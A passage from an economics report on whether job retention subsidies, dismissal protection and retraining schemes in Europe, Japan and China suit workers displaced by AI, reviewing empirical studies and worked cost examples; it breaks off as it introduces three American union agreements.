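The studies above follow workers between firms in the same industry, but AI is more likely to force people to change occupation. The closest evidence is a joint study by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, and economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), summarised in Indeed Hiring Lab (2024). The researchers compared the jobs employers advertised with the jobs people clicked on, across 55 occupational categories in 19 countries from January 2019 to January 2023.

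Their measure of mismatch is half the sum of the gaps between each occupation's share of clicks and its share of vacancies. If services attract 30% of clicks but have 10% of vacancies, and manufacturing accounts for the rest of both, mismatch is 20%. It would be zero if jobs were equally hard to fill in every occupation.

During the pandemic, about 6% of vacancies and 6% of clicks shifted between occupations in three months. At the pre-pandemic pace, these shifts would have taken more than three years for vacancies and about two for clicks. Mismatch rose from about 26% to almost 30% and returned to its old level in 2022, although the mix of jobs remained different from before.

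Mismatch fell more slowly in countries with short-time work. The researchers think this is because people on reduced hours in shrinking occupations put off looking for other work, while growing industries struggled to recruit. Wage subsidies had no discernible effect on mismatch, perhaps because firms could collect them without keeping every worker. If so, the subsidies slowed movement less because they kept fewer people in their jobs, which is not an advantage in a scheme meant to save jobs.

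The study lists 14 countries with short-time work, so the comparison group has at most five. The 14 include the United States, where very few firms used it. Clicks also measure interest rather than actual moves. Even so, this evidence fits AI best, because the change in the mix of jobs was lasting. *Occupational reallocation and mismatch in the wake of the Covid-19 pandemic*, the full study, finds that mismatch was back to its old level by the end of 2022, on average across the countries. Short-time work seems to have delayed the adjustment without preventing it.

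### Support that lasts for years

Japan has paid firms to keep surplus staff since 1975 through its employment adjustment subsidy. It also had the largest job loss in Hijzen and Martin's comparison, described earlier. They attribute this loss to support continuing into the recovery.

Individual Japanese firms seem to have benefited from the subsidy. Cahuc describes a study by Kato and Kodama, who compared firms that used it with similar firms that did not, between 2008 and 2014. They found no discernible effect on employment, but subsidized firms had higher sales and a higher return on assets afterwards. Kato and Kodama suggest that sharing the loss of work, instead of dismissing a few people, made employees more willing to accept changes in how the firm operated.

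If that is right, the retained workers were worth keeping, and few of their jobs were unproductive. But managers who choose to share out the work may differ from other managers in ways the data do not record. In Italy, Biancardi, Lucifora and Origo found that short-time work reduced firms' return on assets. Firms that kept their staff could also have earned higher profits while other firms lost out because they could not recruit, which would explain Hijzen and Martin's result.

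Research on zombie firms suggests that support that doesn't end can keep unproductive companies open and lower productivity. The term became common in studies of Japan in the 1990s, when banks kept lending to borrowers who could not repay. *Do government subsidies lead to TFP losses?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges between 2007 and 2022. Government subsidies made unproductive companies less likely to close and more likely to become zombies, and lowered total factor productivity overall. The productivity loss that came through zombie firms was largest in industries with many state-owned companies.

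These findings concern subsidies to companies in general, not payments for keeping workers, which usually have a time limit. They apply best to schemes that firms can use repeatedly, as some large French manufacturers have done. A subsidy for jobs displaced by AI would face the same pressure to continue, because the worker would still cost more than they produce each time the support came up for renewal.

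### Which firms AI puts in difficulty

A job that AI has taken over will probably not come back, and Italy's scheme did the most harm when jobs did not come back. If the job is gone for good, each month in the old post delays a move that the worker will have to make anyway. The mismatch evidence supports the same concern, since the people who most need to consider a new occupation may be slowest to do so while their old employer still pays them.

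On the other hand, Italy's losses came from weak firms that held on to workers. The workers whose outcomes stayed better than those of laid-off workers were in the more productive firms. An insurer that adopts AI successfully may be one of the most productive firms in its industry. If it needs fraud investigators and trains surplus clerks to do that work, the clerks move to better jobs within the firm. The studies above would miss this reallocation because they count only moves between employers.

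A firm's productivity is a poor guide to any one clerk's productivity, however. If software already does her work and the firm has no other job for her, she adds almost nothing even at a highly productive insurer, and she might add more at a less productive hospital. The subsidy would then keep an unproductive job alive at a productive firm, and the tests that researchers used in the pandemic would not detect it.

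A scheme's rules could also direct the money back to weak firms. Some companies will struggle because their rivals adopted AI first. Suppose one insurer automates its claims and cuts its prices, and a slower competitor loses a third of its customers. A scheme that requires a fall in revenue would refuse the first insurer and subsidise the second. The second insurer's staff would stay in jobs that its rival's software does more cheaply, while the first insurer looked for sales staff and investigators. Admitting growing firms would avoid this bias but bring back the deadweight that revenue tests are meant to prevent.

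How much the economy loses also depends on whether other firms are hiring. In the earlier example, an employee produces 3,000 a month in her old job and could produce 3,600 elsewhere after three months of searching. Keeping her for a year loses 7,200 if the search takes three months whenever it starts. But if few firms are hiring now, and her search would take eight months today but only three a year from now, keeping her for the year avoids five months of unemployment. Those months are worth 18,000 in output, so after subtracting the 7,200, keeping her raises total output by 10,800.

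Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US hiring rates have fallen since 2022 for every age group, which strengthens the case for waiting. The Italian results weaken it a little, because the scheme led ineligible firms to hire fewer people even in a deep recession, when they should have had plenty of applicants.

Delaying a layoff also pays only if the worker's job search would be shorter later. Searches usually get shorter when a recession ends, but a claims clerk has less reason to expect that, because more insurers may have automated by next year. If her search lengthened from three months to five, the loss from keeping her for the year would double to 14,400.

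## What happens where dismissal is hard by law or custom?

A government can also keep people in their jobs at employers' expense, by making dismissal slow, costly or forbidden. This obligation doesn't run out after 12 months, as a subsidy might. Several countries with strong rules or customs against dismissal have also automated heavily. Their experience is closer to AI displacement than any recession is, because work taken over by a welding robot doesn't return to workers when sales recover.

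### How the rules work in Germany and Japan

German firms may automate jobs and dismiss the people who did them. But a firm with more than ten employees must first offer the worker any suitable vacancy, including one they could fill after reasonable retraining. If it has to choose among people in similar jobs, it must weigh their length of service, age, dependants and disabilities, so the youngest and newest are usually dismissed first. It must also consult the works council, which employees elect and which can negotiate alternatives.

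An insurer with 60 surplus clerks and 20 openings for fraud investigators must therefore consider its clerks for those openings before dismissing them. If it has no openings, the law delays the dismissals and makes them more expensive but doesn't prevent them.

In Japan, custom plays a larger part in limiting dismissals. Large companies have traditionally hired people straight from school or university, without a particular job in mind, and kept them until retirement age. Pay rises with length of service. In return, employees accept transfers to other departments, cities or affiliated companies.

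Japanese courts turned much of this custom into law. A dismissal is void if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds. When a company dismisses people to save money, judges ask whether it needed to cut staff, tried other measures first, chose people fairly and consulted them. Those other measures include transfers and a recruitment freeze, so the law steers companies towards cutting hiring before they dismiss anyone.

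Japanese employers can usually transfer staff without their consent, which makes redeployment easy. But in April 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer needs an employee's consent to move them to a different type of work if the two had agreed to limit the job to one type. Some large Japanese companies now hire for specific jobs, and the ruling makes it harder for them to move those employees when software takes over the work.

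Long-term employment in Japan has weakened slowly. The economists Daiji Kawaguchi and Yuko Ueno estimated in 2013 that workers born in 1970 had spent about a fifth less time with their employers than those born in 1944. More than a third of employees now work on part-time, fixed-term or agency contracts that carry no expectation of a lifelong job, and about two-thirds of them are women. The custom has always been weaker in small firms.

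### Robots in German factories

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed study of workers whose employers automated under rules like these. It covers 402 local labour markets in Germany from 1994 to 2014, using social security records that show where each person worked and in what occupation.

The researchers knew how many robots each industry had installed but not where, so they estimated each area's exposure from the industries it had in 1994. Towns that made cars were the most exposed, because car makers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers. A boom in German industry could have raised both robot use and employment, so the researchers used only the part of each area's exposure that they could predict from robot installations in seven other European countries.

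Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs in the rest of the local economy. Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy from each other, such as IT, cleaning and security. Total employment hardly changed.

The table below shows who accounted for the lost manufacturing jobs, scaled to a net loss of 100.

| Group | Change in manufacturing jobs |
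|---|---|
| Manufacturing workers in 1994, still at the same plant | +37 |
| Manufacturing workers in 1994, now at another plant | −54 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −53 |
| People who were out of work in 1994 | −19 |
| People from other sectors or regions | −11 |

Existing workers were more likely to stay at the same plant and less likely to move to another factory. On balance they lost 17 of the 100 jobs, while young people starting work lost 53. Under the more cautious of the study's two methods for measuring uncertainty, the rise in staying at the same plant is statistically significant, but the total loss of manufacturing jobs and the loss for young people are not.

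People spent about three-quarters of their additional time at their original plant in a different occupation. The new occupations generally paid more and involved fewer routine tasks. This is redeployment in the sense used here, and it happened without a subsidy for it. Dauth and colleagues suggest that firing costs made layoffs expensive and that robots made the plants more productive, which created other work to move people into.

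Young people mostly adjusted by starting their careers in services instead of factories. They also became more likely to get a degree and less likely to complete an apprenticeship. Some may have ended up better off than they would have been in a factory.

### Whether the retained workers gained

The researchers also followed 720,562 manufacturing workers who in 1994 were aged 22 to 44 and had been in their jobs for at least two years. Over 20 years, a worker in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure spent 171 more days with the original employer than one in an industry at the 25th percentile. But total time in work was only about 30 days longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

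Earnings followed the same pattern. Over the 20 years, the more exposed worker earned more at the original plant, by about 43% of a year's pay, and less everywhere else, by about 52%. The net loss of 8.7%, or roughly €3,400, is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Machine operators, whose tasks robots do, lost about 41% of a year's pay.

So retention did not raise the average exposed worker's earnings. Workers stayed at their firms instead of moving to others, partly because other factories were also automating and had fewer jobs. Those who stayed benefited from their new roles, but those who had to leave lost earnings and did not easily recover them.

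It is harder to say how much of this was due to employment protection, because German dismissal law is national and the study cannot compare areas with and without it. Dauth and colleagues instead split the areas by the share of workers in unions, as a sign of how strongly local institutions favoured existing staff. The retention effect was twice as large in the more unionised areas.

Young people's entry fell about a third as much in the more unionised areas as in the less unionised ones, and manufacturing there lost fewer jobs overall. If protecting existing staff shut out newcomers, entry should have fallen more in the more unionised areas. The estimates are imprecise, and the two groups of areas may differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, but the results don't support the idea that saving older workers' jobs takes jobs from younger ones.

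Two features of the German case may not carry over to AI. Robots arrived slowly, with the average area gaining fewer than five per thousand workers in 20 years, so firms had time to let people retire and to move others. The gains in local service jobs came from robots in the car industry, which sells worldwide, whereas an insurer that cuts the cost of processing claims will not receive many more claims to process.

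### Robots in Japan

In Japan, robots seem to have raised employment even in manufacturing. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, used records of robot shipments from 1978 to 2017, with prices for each type of robot. The price of welding robots fell sharply, while the price of assembly robots fell more slowly. Vehicle makers mainly use welding robots and electronics makers mainly use assembly robots, so the cost of automating fell at different rates in different industries, for reasons largely unrelated to how well each industry was doing.

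A 1% fall in the price of robots raised the number in use by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. Adachi and colleagues attribute the rise in employment to lower production costs, which led firms to cut their prices and sell more, so they needed more people for the remaining tasks. The result held when they left out the industries that use the most robots, whose own demand might have driven robot prices.

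They also compared local areas, as the German study did. One more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%, almost all of it in manufacturing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's equivalent estimate for the US is a fall of 1.6%.

The study doesn't test whether long-term employment explains this difference. It counts jobs and doesn't follow individual workers, so it cannot show whether displaced welders stayed with their companies. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the researchers describe Japan's experience as unusual because the country adopted robots very early and made them at home. Some of the added jobs may therefore have been at firms that benefited from building robots.

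*Robotics technology and firm-level employment adjustment in Japan* comes closer to the question because it uses employment data for each division of Japanese manufacturers. In industries that installed more robots, firms had higher rates of job creation within their own divisions. This is consistent with companies moving workers between divisions, although divisions can also grow by recruiting.

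### Dutch firms that automated

The German and Japanese studies measure robots across an industry or area, so some of the workers they cover may never have worked in a plant that had robots. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) looks at individual firms in the Netherlands, where employers normally need permission from a public agency or a court to dismiss a permanent employee.

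Dutch firms report what they pay outside specialists for automation, which includes self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. These data cover offices and shops as well as factories, so they are more relevant to AI than the robot data. A 2020 draft of the study by Bessen and colleagues covers 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016. It defines an automation event as a year in which the ratio of a firm's automation costs to its other costs was at least three times its usual level. About 29% of the firms had one.

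They then compared people who had been with their firm for at least three years with workers in the same industry, on similar pay, whose firms had automation events at other times. This is better than a comparison with firms that never automate, because automating firms were already growing faster.

Over five years, workers at automating firms lost the equivalent of 9% of one year's earnings. The loss came from time out of work, since pay for those in work did not clearly change. An earlier draft of the study put the loss at 10%, or about €4,000, of which extra benefits replaced only about €600. By the fifth year, these workers were leaving their firms at a rate of 12.5% a year, against 8.8% in the comparison group.

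Averages of this kind can hide large individual losses. If a tenth of the workers had borne the whole loss, each of them would have lost about €40,000. Losses were larger for older workers and at smaller firms. Some older workers also retired early.

Even so, workers left gradually, and in much smaller numbers than in a mass layoff, as Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) noted in *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the paper. Permanent contracts may partly explain this, but firms also take time to get new systems working. Spending on computers had no such effect on workers, so the type of technology matters.

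People with less than three years at the firm did not lose income, which seems to contradict the German pattern. They may have had fewer skills useful only to that employer, or firms may have hired them with the new system in mind. But the comparison covers only people already employed there. In another study of Dutch firms, *Firm-Level Automation* (2020), Bessen and colleagues found that employment growth slowed markedly around an automation event. Some of that slowdown would have affected job applicants, whom neither comparison includes.

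Dutch and German workers probably fared differently for several reasons. German manufacturers were expanding their exports and could use the workers they kept, while a Dutch shop with self-service checkouts may have had no other work for its cashiers. The German study also averages over 20 years, so temporary losses affect its results less than they would over five years.

### What protection does to productivity

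Employment protection can lower productivity because firms keep people they would otherwise replace and hesitate to hire when business is good. Economists have tested this by studying changes in the law that affected only some firms.

Between 1970 and 1999, courts in different US states began at different times to let workers sue over unfair dismissal. Autor, Kerr and Kugler (2007), in *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?*, found that in the states that did this, fewer people moved in and out of jobs and fewer new firms opened. Existing plants invested in more equipment, but their total factor productivity fell.

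Employment in those states also grew strongly, which higher dismissal costs should not cause. The working-paper version, *Do Employment Protections Reduce Productivity?*, therefore described its findings as "suggestive but tentative".

European evidence is similar. *Employment Protection Legislation and Job Reallocation across Sectors, Firms and Workers* (Cahuc and Palladino, 2024) reviews a Belgian study of a 2013 law that raised the cost of dismissing manual workers but had unclear effects for office staff. Revenue-based productivity fell by 5.6% at firms that relied on manual workers, relative to the others. Most of the drop came from worse decisions about whom to hire and dismiss. An Italian reform that made unfair dismissal more costly for firms with fewer than 15 employees also lowered their productivity.

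These comparisons miss effects on the rest of the economy, which researchers estimate with models. In one model that Cahuc and Palladino describe, a dismissal cost of a year's pay reduces productivity by about 2%. In another, six months' pay reduces it by 3% and five years' pay by 21%. The second model finds a larger loss from half the dismissal cost, so the estimates depend heavily on the model. The severance in the earlier worked example was 6,000, or six weeks' pay, and would reduce productivity much less.

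Dismissal costs may matter most for firms trying something new. Suppose a firm could launch a service that needs 50 new employees. The firm has an even chance of gaining 1,000,000 or losing 800,000, so on average it gains 100,000. If it has to pay 6,000 to dismiss each employee when the launch fails, the loss rises to 1,100,000, and the average gain becomes an average loss of 50,000. The firm therefore doesn't launch the service or create the 50 jobs.

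In *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind (2010) model firms' choice between a safe technology and a risky one. The model matches their finding in industry data that risky and innovative sectors are smaller in countries with strict employment protection. In their simulations, the arrival of information technology in the mid-1990s widened this gap between countries, which explains a considerable part of Europe's productivity slowdown relative to the United States. AI is also risky for the firms adopting it, so it could widen the gap again.

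Employment protection can also push established firms to innovate. In a model by Mukoyama and Osotimehin, which Cahuc and Palladino summarise, a company with too many employees gains twice from a successful new product, because it earns more and avoids paying to dismiss people. An insurer that would find it expensive to dismiss 60 clerks has the same reason to find something else for them to sell. New firms have no surplus staff and face only the extra cost, so they innovate less. Whether growth rises or falls depends on which kind of firm does most of the innovating.

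### Whether protection slows automation or speeds it up

Research is divided on whether strict dismissal rules discourage firms from adopting labour-saving technology, but several studies suggest that they do. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2021) compared 19 Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found fewer robots where dismissal law was stricter. In *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*, a European Commission paper from April 2026, Canton found less adoption of AI where employment protection is strict, most clearly among large established firms. The link was weaker for digital tools that a firm can add without reorganising.

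Both compare countries that differ in many other ways, such as pay, industries and firm size. Canton's finding about large firms is more informative, because large firms have the most staff to reorganise and so the most to lose from high dismissal costs.

Other research suggests that job protection encourages automation. The US plants in Autor, Kerr and Kugler's study bought more equipment after dismissal became riskier, and so did the small Italian firms. Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2021) argue that regulation makes low-skilled labour more expensive, so firms mechanise that work. Productivity may then rise or fall in low-skill sectors, because firms use more machinery but use workers less efficiently, while in high-skill sectors it should fall.

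The clearest evidence here concerns temporary workers. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied European reforms between 2000 and 2016 that made temporary staff much easier to employ. Relative to earlier levels, the share of innovating firms that introduced new products rose by 15%, and the share that concentrated on new production processes fell by 35%. Firms that could easily adjust their staff had less reason to look for ways to do without them.

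The two groups of findings are compatible if strict protection slows automation of jobs that people hold and speeds it up for jobs that fall vacant. Suppose a clerk costs 4,000 a month and software can do the same work for 3,900. Replacing a current clerk saves 100 a month but costs 6,000 in severance, which takes five years to recover. When a clerk leaves, the firm can switch to the software without paying severance. Strict protection also gives it a reason to switch, because it might later have to pay severance to a new clerk.

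This would explain why large incumbents, which have many filled posts, adopt less AI where dismissal rules are strict, even though the same rules raise investment in machinery elsewhere. But none of these studies tests the distinction directly.

Generous support for people who lose their jobs may make firms more willing to automate. Lommerud and Straume (2008), in *Employment Protection versus Flexicurity*, compared strict protection with flexicurity, which combines easier dismissal with better income for people out of work. In their model of unionised firms, moving towards flexicurity always strengthens the incentive to adopt labour-saving technology. Firms pay less to dismiss people, and higher incomes for people out of work push up wages, so replacing each worker saves more. Denmark, the usual example of flexicurity, protects workers' incomes rather than their jobs at a particular firm.

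### When the employer's reason is AI

China has had some of the first legal decisions on whether an employer may dismiss someone because AI now does the job. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The worker then gets a month's pay for each year of service, with a cap for high earners. If the dismissal is unlawful, the worker can demand the job back or take double that amount.

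In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published a case about a man who had collected map data by hand until his company automated the work with AI. The company closed his department and dismissed him, citing a major change in circumstances. The arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful. They held that adopting AI was an ordinary business decision, not an event beyond the company's control like a relocation forced on it by the state, and that the company could not pass the risk on to the worker.

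Under this reasoning, an employer that adopts AI should first try to negotiate new terms, retrain the worker or offer another suitable post. This mostly makes dismissal more expensive rather than preventing it. The cost of dismissing someone with ten years' service rises from ten months' pay to twenty. If the software saves 30% of the worker's pay, the employer recovers that cost in about 67 months instead of 33. Replacing a worker in their thirties would still save money, but replacing one due to retire in four years probably would not.

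The same case could end differently in Germany, where automation is a valid reason for dismissal once the firm has met the conditions described earlier. Chinese law also gives employers a reason to attribute dismissals caused by AI to falling sales, while some American employers have a reason to attribute other dismissals to AI.

None of these rules covers people whom firms decide not to hire. In France, which has strict protection for permanent staff, the Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. We would expect this pattern early on if firms were adjusting to AI by hiring fewer people, though a fall in permanent contracts could also mean that firms now start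 more young people on temporary ones.

### A simulated ban on dismissal

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses a simulation of 300 people and 25 firms to separate jobs lost when firms dismiss workers from jobs lost when firms fill vacancies with AI. AI systems apply for vacancies as workers do, and firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough. A firm also replaces an employee with AI if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of dismissal.

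In Fofanah's model, when AI costs 70% of a human wage, 12.2 fewer people have jobs than if AI had never entered, about 4% of the total. Making dismissal so expensive that no firm would pay for it, in effect a ban, cuts the loss by about 60%, to 5.0 jobs. The rest of the loss comes from firms filling vacant posts with AI.

If AI costs as much as a person, firms have no reason to dismiss anyone, so a ban on dismissal has no effect, but 27.7 fewer people have jobs. Cheap AI encourages firms to expand, which creates vacancies that people can fill. Expensive AI leads to much less expansion but still takes many of the vacancies, because each AI system without a post applies to several firms in every period until it is hired.

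Fofanah acknowledges that the parameters are not estimated from any real labour market, so the size of these numbers means little. Wages in the model are fixed, so people cannot compete by accepting less. The model also assumes that companies choose between software and job applicants one vacancy at a time, which is doubtful. The results depend more on how strongly customers respond to lower prices than on most other assumptions. When demand is less responsive, the loss at 70% of the wage rises to 21.6 jobs, of which hiring accounts for 13.0. When demand is very responsive, the loss almost disappears.

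The simulation probably also makes the ban look better than it would be in practice, because its firms ignore the cost of dismissal when they decide whether to open a post or whom to hire. Real employers would consider that a new clerk might be owed severance and software would not, so some of the jobs that went to people in the simulation would go to AI.

### Who gains and who pays

Protection most helps long-serving permanent employees at firms that have other work for them. The clearest example is German factory workers who moved to better jobs in the same plant. Protection does much less for long-serving employees whose firms have nothing else to offer, as the Dutch figures for older workers suggest. It may even hurt some of them. Cahuc and Palladino cite evidence that workers in countries with stricter protection are less likely to quit, and a clerk who stays for the security may be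 older and find it harder to get another job when this one ends.

Newcomers are most at risk of being harmed by strong dismissal protection. Where firing permanent staff is expensive, firms try people out on temporary contracts, which tend to pay less and involve less training. Cahuc and Palladino report an estimate that protection accounted for about 12% of temporary work in Italy in 2008–2009. In France, where the cost of dismissal rises with length of service, the law shortened some low-skilled recruits' jobs because firms let them go before that cost built up.

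But employment protection is not the only cause of young people's difficulties with AI. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has also fallen behind in the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff at will. Firms everywhere find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to dismiss someone, and strict law adds to that preference.

Employers bear some of the cost too. An insurer that keeps 60 clerks it doesn't need, each producing 1,000 a month less than they cost, loses 720,000 a year. Customers bear part of that through higher prices, and other employees through smaller pay rises. A large company with growing sales can absorb such a loss, but a small one may go out of business, and then the protected jobs are lost as well.

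How these gains and losses compare depends on what other work newcomers can find. In Germany, the service sector grew enough to employ the young people whom factories no longer hired, so protecting existing staff did young people relatively little harm. AI could affect the office and service jobs that took in those young Germans more than it affects factories. If openings shrink across all of these at once, keeping a displaced worker is more likely to take a job that a newcomer needed.

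## Can a scheme keep workers whose old job is gone for good?

Ordinary short-time work schemes are meant for temporary drops in work, so an insurer whose software has permanently replaced its clerks cannot use them. Several European countries also run schemes for lasting change, which pay for a limited time while workers train or look for other work.

| Scheme | What triggers it | Who pays | Training | Longest support |
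|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: CIGS for restructuring | A firm's reorganisation plan | Social insurance, plus a fee from the firm | Compulsory under recent reforms | 24 months |
| Spain: sectoral RED mechanism | The cabinet declares that an industry faces permanent change | The state | The firm must submit a retraining plan | 24 months |
| France: long-term partial activity | A lasting fall in a firm's activity | The state and the firm | Set by an agreement with unions | 36 months |
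| Germany: qualification allowance | Structural change affects a fifth of the staff, or a tenth in smaller firms | The employment agency pays the trainee, the firm pays for the course | More than 120 hours | Length of the course |
| Germany: transfer company | A permanent, unavoidable loss of work | The employment agency and the old employer | Optional, usually short | 12 months |

### Italy's restructuring scheme

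Italy created CIGS in 1968 for large companies in crisis or reorganising. The temporary job gains described earlier came almost entirely from the 12-month crisis version, so they are only indirect evidence about the 24-month restructuring version.

Reforms since 2015 have made it more expensive for firms to use the scheme for long periods. A firm now generally pays 9% of the wages for idle hours during its first year on the scheme in any five-year period, 12% during the second and 15% after that. If it halves the hours of a clerk who earns 4,000 a month, it pays 180 a month in the first year and 240 in the second. This is a mild form of experience rating, since the firm still saves most of her pay for the hours she doesn't work.

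Since 2022, a firm that cannot take workers back after a restructuring has been able to agree with unions on up to 12 more months of support while those workers prepare for other jobs. The reforms added training, personal job-search support and a wage subsidy for the next employer, according to *Job retention schemes in perspective*, the European Commission's 2025 review. At the time of the review, researchers had not yet evaluated any of these measures.

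The review recommends short-time work in a restructuring if the firm is viable and will resume normal operations afterwards. If the firm is not viable, it recommends adding training and job-search help, because shorter hours alone would only delay workers' moves to other jobs. An insurer that has automated its claims department and no longer needs 60 clerks is still a viable firm, so it passes the review's test for short-time work alone. But by the review's reasoning about delay, those clerks also need training and job-search help.

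### Spain and France

Spain's RED mechanism, introduced at the end of 2021, has a version for industries that face permanent change. The cabinet must first activate it for the industry, and each firm then applies with a plan to retrain the affected staff. Workers receive 70% of their previous pay for lost hours, up to a cap, without using up their unemployment benefit entitlement. Firms that provide training pay 40% less in social security contributions for those hours, and must keep the workers for six months afterwards. *A review of the effectiveness of short-time work programmes* (Vaquero García, 2025) describes a similar ban on dismissal in the earlier pandemic scheme, which also gave workers priority for courses in digital skills.

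The government first activated the sectoral version in 2022, for travel agencies, which were losing customers to online booking but also recovering from the pandemic. The next activation was for car manufacturers and mainly benefited Ford's plant near Valencia, which was waiting for a new model to build. In both cases some of the work was likely to return, so neither was a clear test of what happens when it does not.

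The trigger also fits AI poorly. Claims clerks work for insurers, but people in banks, hospitals and town halls do similar tasks. A cabinet would have to declare each of these industries to be in permanent change, including some that are growing.

France introduced its long-term partial activity scheme in 2020 for firms facing a lasting fall in activity that did not threaten their survival. A firm needed a union agreement, either its own or one covering its industry, that included commitments on jobs and training. It could normally cut hours by no more than 40%. Support initially lasted up to 24 months, and the government later extended the limit to 36.

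Suppose a French firm cuts the hours of an employee who earns €4,000 a month by 40%. She loses €1,600 in pay and receives 70% of that, €1,120, for the hours she no longer works. The state refunds €960 of the €1,120, so the firm pays €160. In total, she receives €3,520 a month for a three-day week, and the firm pays €2,560.

This is generous support for a machinist whose factory has fewer orders, but the scheme's conditions, like the revenue tests described earlier, exclude a growing insurer. France stopped accepting new agreements at the end of 2022 and opened a similar scheme in 2025, which offers up to 18 months of support and puts more emphasis on training.

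### Germany's allowance for learning a new job in the same firm

Germany's qualification allowance, the Qualifizierungsgeld, is the closest existing scheme to a subsidy for redeployment. The German employers' confederation, BDA, gives its start date as 1 April 2024 in *FAQ Weiterbildungsförderung Beschäftigter* (2024). According to a fact sheet published by Bernd Rützel, a Social Democratic member of parliament, the allowance is for employees who would otherwise lose their jobs but could stay with the firm after training. The firm pays for a course and releases them to attend it, and the Federal Employment Agency replaces part of their pay at the same rate as Kurzarbeit.

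The firm does not have to be in difficulty, so a profitable insurer could qualify. Unless it is very small, the firm needs an agreement with its union or works council. The training must prepare people for lasting jobs in the same company.

The allowance could make retraining cheaper than replacement in an earlier example, in which retraining a clerk cost 18,000 and replacing her cost 11,000. Her wages during the three-month course made up 12,000 of the 18,000, and with the allowance the firm no longer pays them. That leaves 6,000 plus the social security contributions the firm still owes on most of her pay, so retraining would be cheaper if those contributions came to less than 5,000.

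If her net pay is 2,600 a month and she has no children, the agency pays her 60% of it, which comes to 4,680 over three months. The government also loses about 3,000 in tax. The total of 7,680 is less than the 12,000 the government would lose if she were out of work for four months. But the allowance saves money only if the firm would otherwise have dismissed her, and the agency has to rely on what the firm tells it for much of that.

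The trainee also loses 1,040 a month unless the employer tops up the allowance. A 2023 motion in the Bundestag, the German parliament, objected that people on low and middle incomes would face considerable losses while training and could not be sure the course would pay off.

### Why few firms use training subsidies

At first, few firms used or knew about Germany's older subsidy for training employees. A guide by Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, attributes this finding to studies by the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the employment agency's research arm. Another motion in the Bundestag in 2023 also attributed low use to a lack of awareness, and called for better advice and faster approval of courses.

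Advice may not be enough, because most firms do not think they need it. In an IAB survey, only 12% of establishments said they needed advice on training from course providers or the employment agency (Ketheeswaran 2026, *Nur eine Minderheit der Betriebe äußert einen Bedarf an Qualifizierungsberatung*). Some of the others may already have good advice, while some may not yet know which jobs will change or may find it easier to hire someone who already has the skills.

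The qualification allowance requires more of a firm than most training subsidies do. Management must identify the jobs that will disappear, negotiate an agreement, find courses of more than 120 hours and have jobs ready for the workers when they finish. A firm that can do all of this has already solved most of the problem and might have retrained its staff without the allowance, so the deadweight may be substantial.

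In April 2026 Springer, Schielke-Ziesing and other members of the Alternative for Germany (AfD) party asked the government how many firms had used the allowance, how many dismissals it had prevented, how much of the training would have happened without it, and whether trainees were still with the firm after six and twelve months (*Arbeits- und sozialpolitische Maßnahmen des Bundesministeriums für Arbeit und Soziales*, 2026). Any serious evaluation would have to answer these questions, and the last is the most important for redeployment.

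### Germany's transfer companies

German employers with no other post for surplus staff can offer them a place in a transfer company. Euroguidance's *Socially responsible restructuring* describes this as a separate legal entity that takes on redundant workers. The workers leave their old employer and sign a fixed-term contract with the transfer company, usually for up to a year. They work no hours but receive a form of short-time pay, and the transfer company helps them train and look for work.

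The worker has left the firm, so this scheme is not retention in the sense used here. Like retention, though, it keeps people out of unemployment for a time, and its effects are better documented than those of any other scheme in the table.

People who enter transfer companies do worse afterwards than colleagues who decline, but this reflects who enters, since someone with a job offer has no reason to join. Fackler, Stegmaier and Upward (2023), in *Safety Net or Helping Hand?*, avoided this problem by comparing all the displaced workers from establishments that offered a transfer company with those from establishments that did not. They then adjusted for the fact that only some of the workers who were offered a place had joined.

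Joining a transfer company raised the chance of having a job five years later by about five percentage points, which *Job retention schemes in perspective* attributes mainly to the training and job-search help. Workers who joined also received more money in the first year, but their later earnings did not differ significantly. These estimates could be biased if establishments that offer transfer companies differ in other ways, such as having stronger unions or more employable staff. Mauer (2026), in *Transfergesellschaften haben langfristig einen positiven Beschäftigungseffekt*, also reports a positive long-run effect on employment.

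Few workers benefit from transfer companies. Eurofound's *Transitional employment agency or transitional company* (2022) puts the number of workers in them at nearly 15,000 in December 2013 and 10,600 in September 2017. Transfer companies were more important in eastern Germany in the early 1990s, when whole industries closed.

Training in transfer companies is usually brief. As of 2020, the former employer paid half the cost and the employment agency paid the rest, up to €2,500 per person (Bundesregierung (2020)). For a course costing €8,000, that would leave €1,500 uncovered. Mypegasus (2024), which runs transfer companies and would gain from more funding, argues that employers do not invest heavily in people who have already left, so most courses are short refreshers.

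Pay expectations can also make it harder to find a new job. In a Bavarian case that Euroguidance describes, only 10% of one group found new jobs during the period studied, because its members were used to salaries well above the market rate. An experienced claims clerk whose pay has risen with length of service could face the same problem.

### Three American agreements

American unions negotiated employer-funded agreements on permanent displacement decades ago. The three below let companies introduce technology in return for a guarantee to existing workers.

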